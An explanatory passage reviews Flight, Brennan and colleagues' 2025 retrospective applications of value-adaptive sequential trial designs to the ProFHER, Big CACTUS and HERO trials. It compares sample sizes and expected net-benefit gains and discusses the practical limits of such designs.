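In *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025) review three applications, all to British trials that had already finished. Besides ProFHER, they cover Big CACTUS, which tested computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, and HERO, which tested the drug hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand.

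| Trial | Pairs in the real trial | Best single batch | Sequential design, average | Gain in expected net benefit from the sequential design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFHER | 125 | 112 | 73 | 0.27% |
| Big CACTUS | 95 | 435 | 166 | 6.7% |
| HERO | 124 | 177 | 174 | 0.19% |

The gains are small in two of the three trials. For ProFHER, the sequential design saves about £0.22 million in trial costs, but the total gain is about £0.14 million because the shorter trial more often picks the worse treatment. Big CACTUS gains the most because the original trial was too small. The review gives the cost of its sequential design as £2.66 million, which is inconsistent with an average of 166 pairs. At the price per pair implied by the other two designs, the cost would be about £1.55 million. In HERO, the two options had nearly equal value, and the estimate would never have crossed the boundary. *The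 performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design*, which analyses HERO in detail, was the second published application of the model to trial data.

Retrospective studies can't show whether investigators can collect cost data fast enough, or whether the extra analyses would use up the savings. Flight and colleagues propose running the cost-based rule alongside a conventional trial without acting on it. They also suggest simulating a design's error rates beforehand and adjusting the assumed cost per patient or population size until the rates are acceptable. That would make the design easier to approve, but the adjusted figures would no longer be estimates of the real costs and benefits. The protocol for ProFHER's successor, *Reverse shoulder arthroplasty versus hemiarthroplasty versus non-surgical treatment for older adults*, describes a conventional superiority trial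 of three treatments in about 40 hospitals, with a cost-effectiveness analysis alongside.
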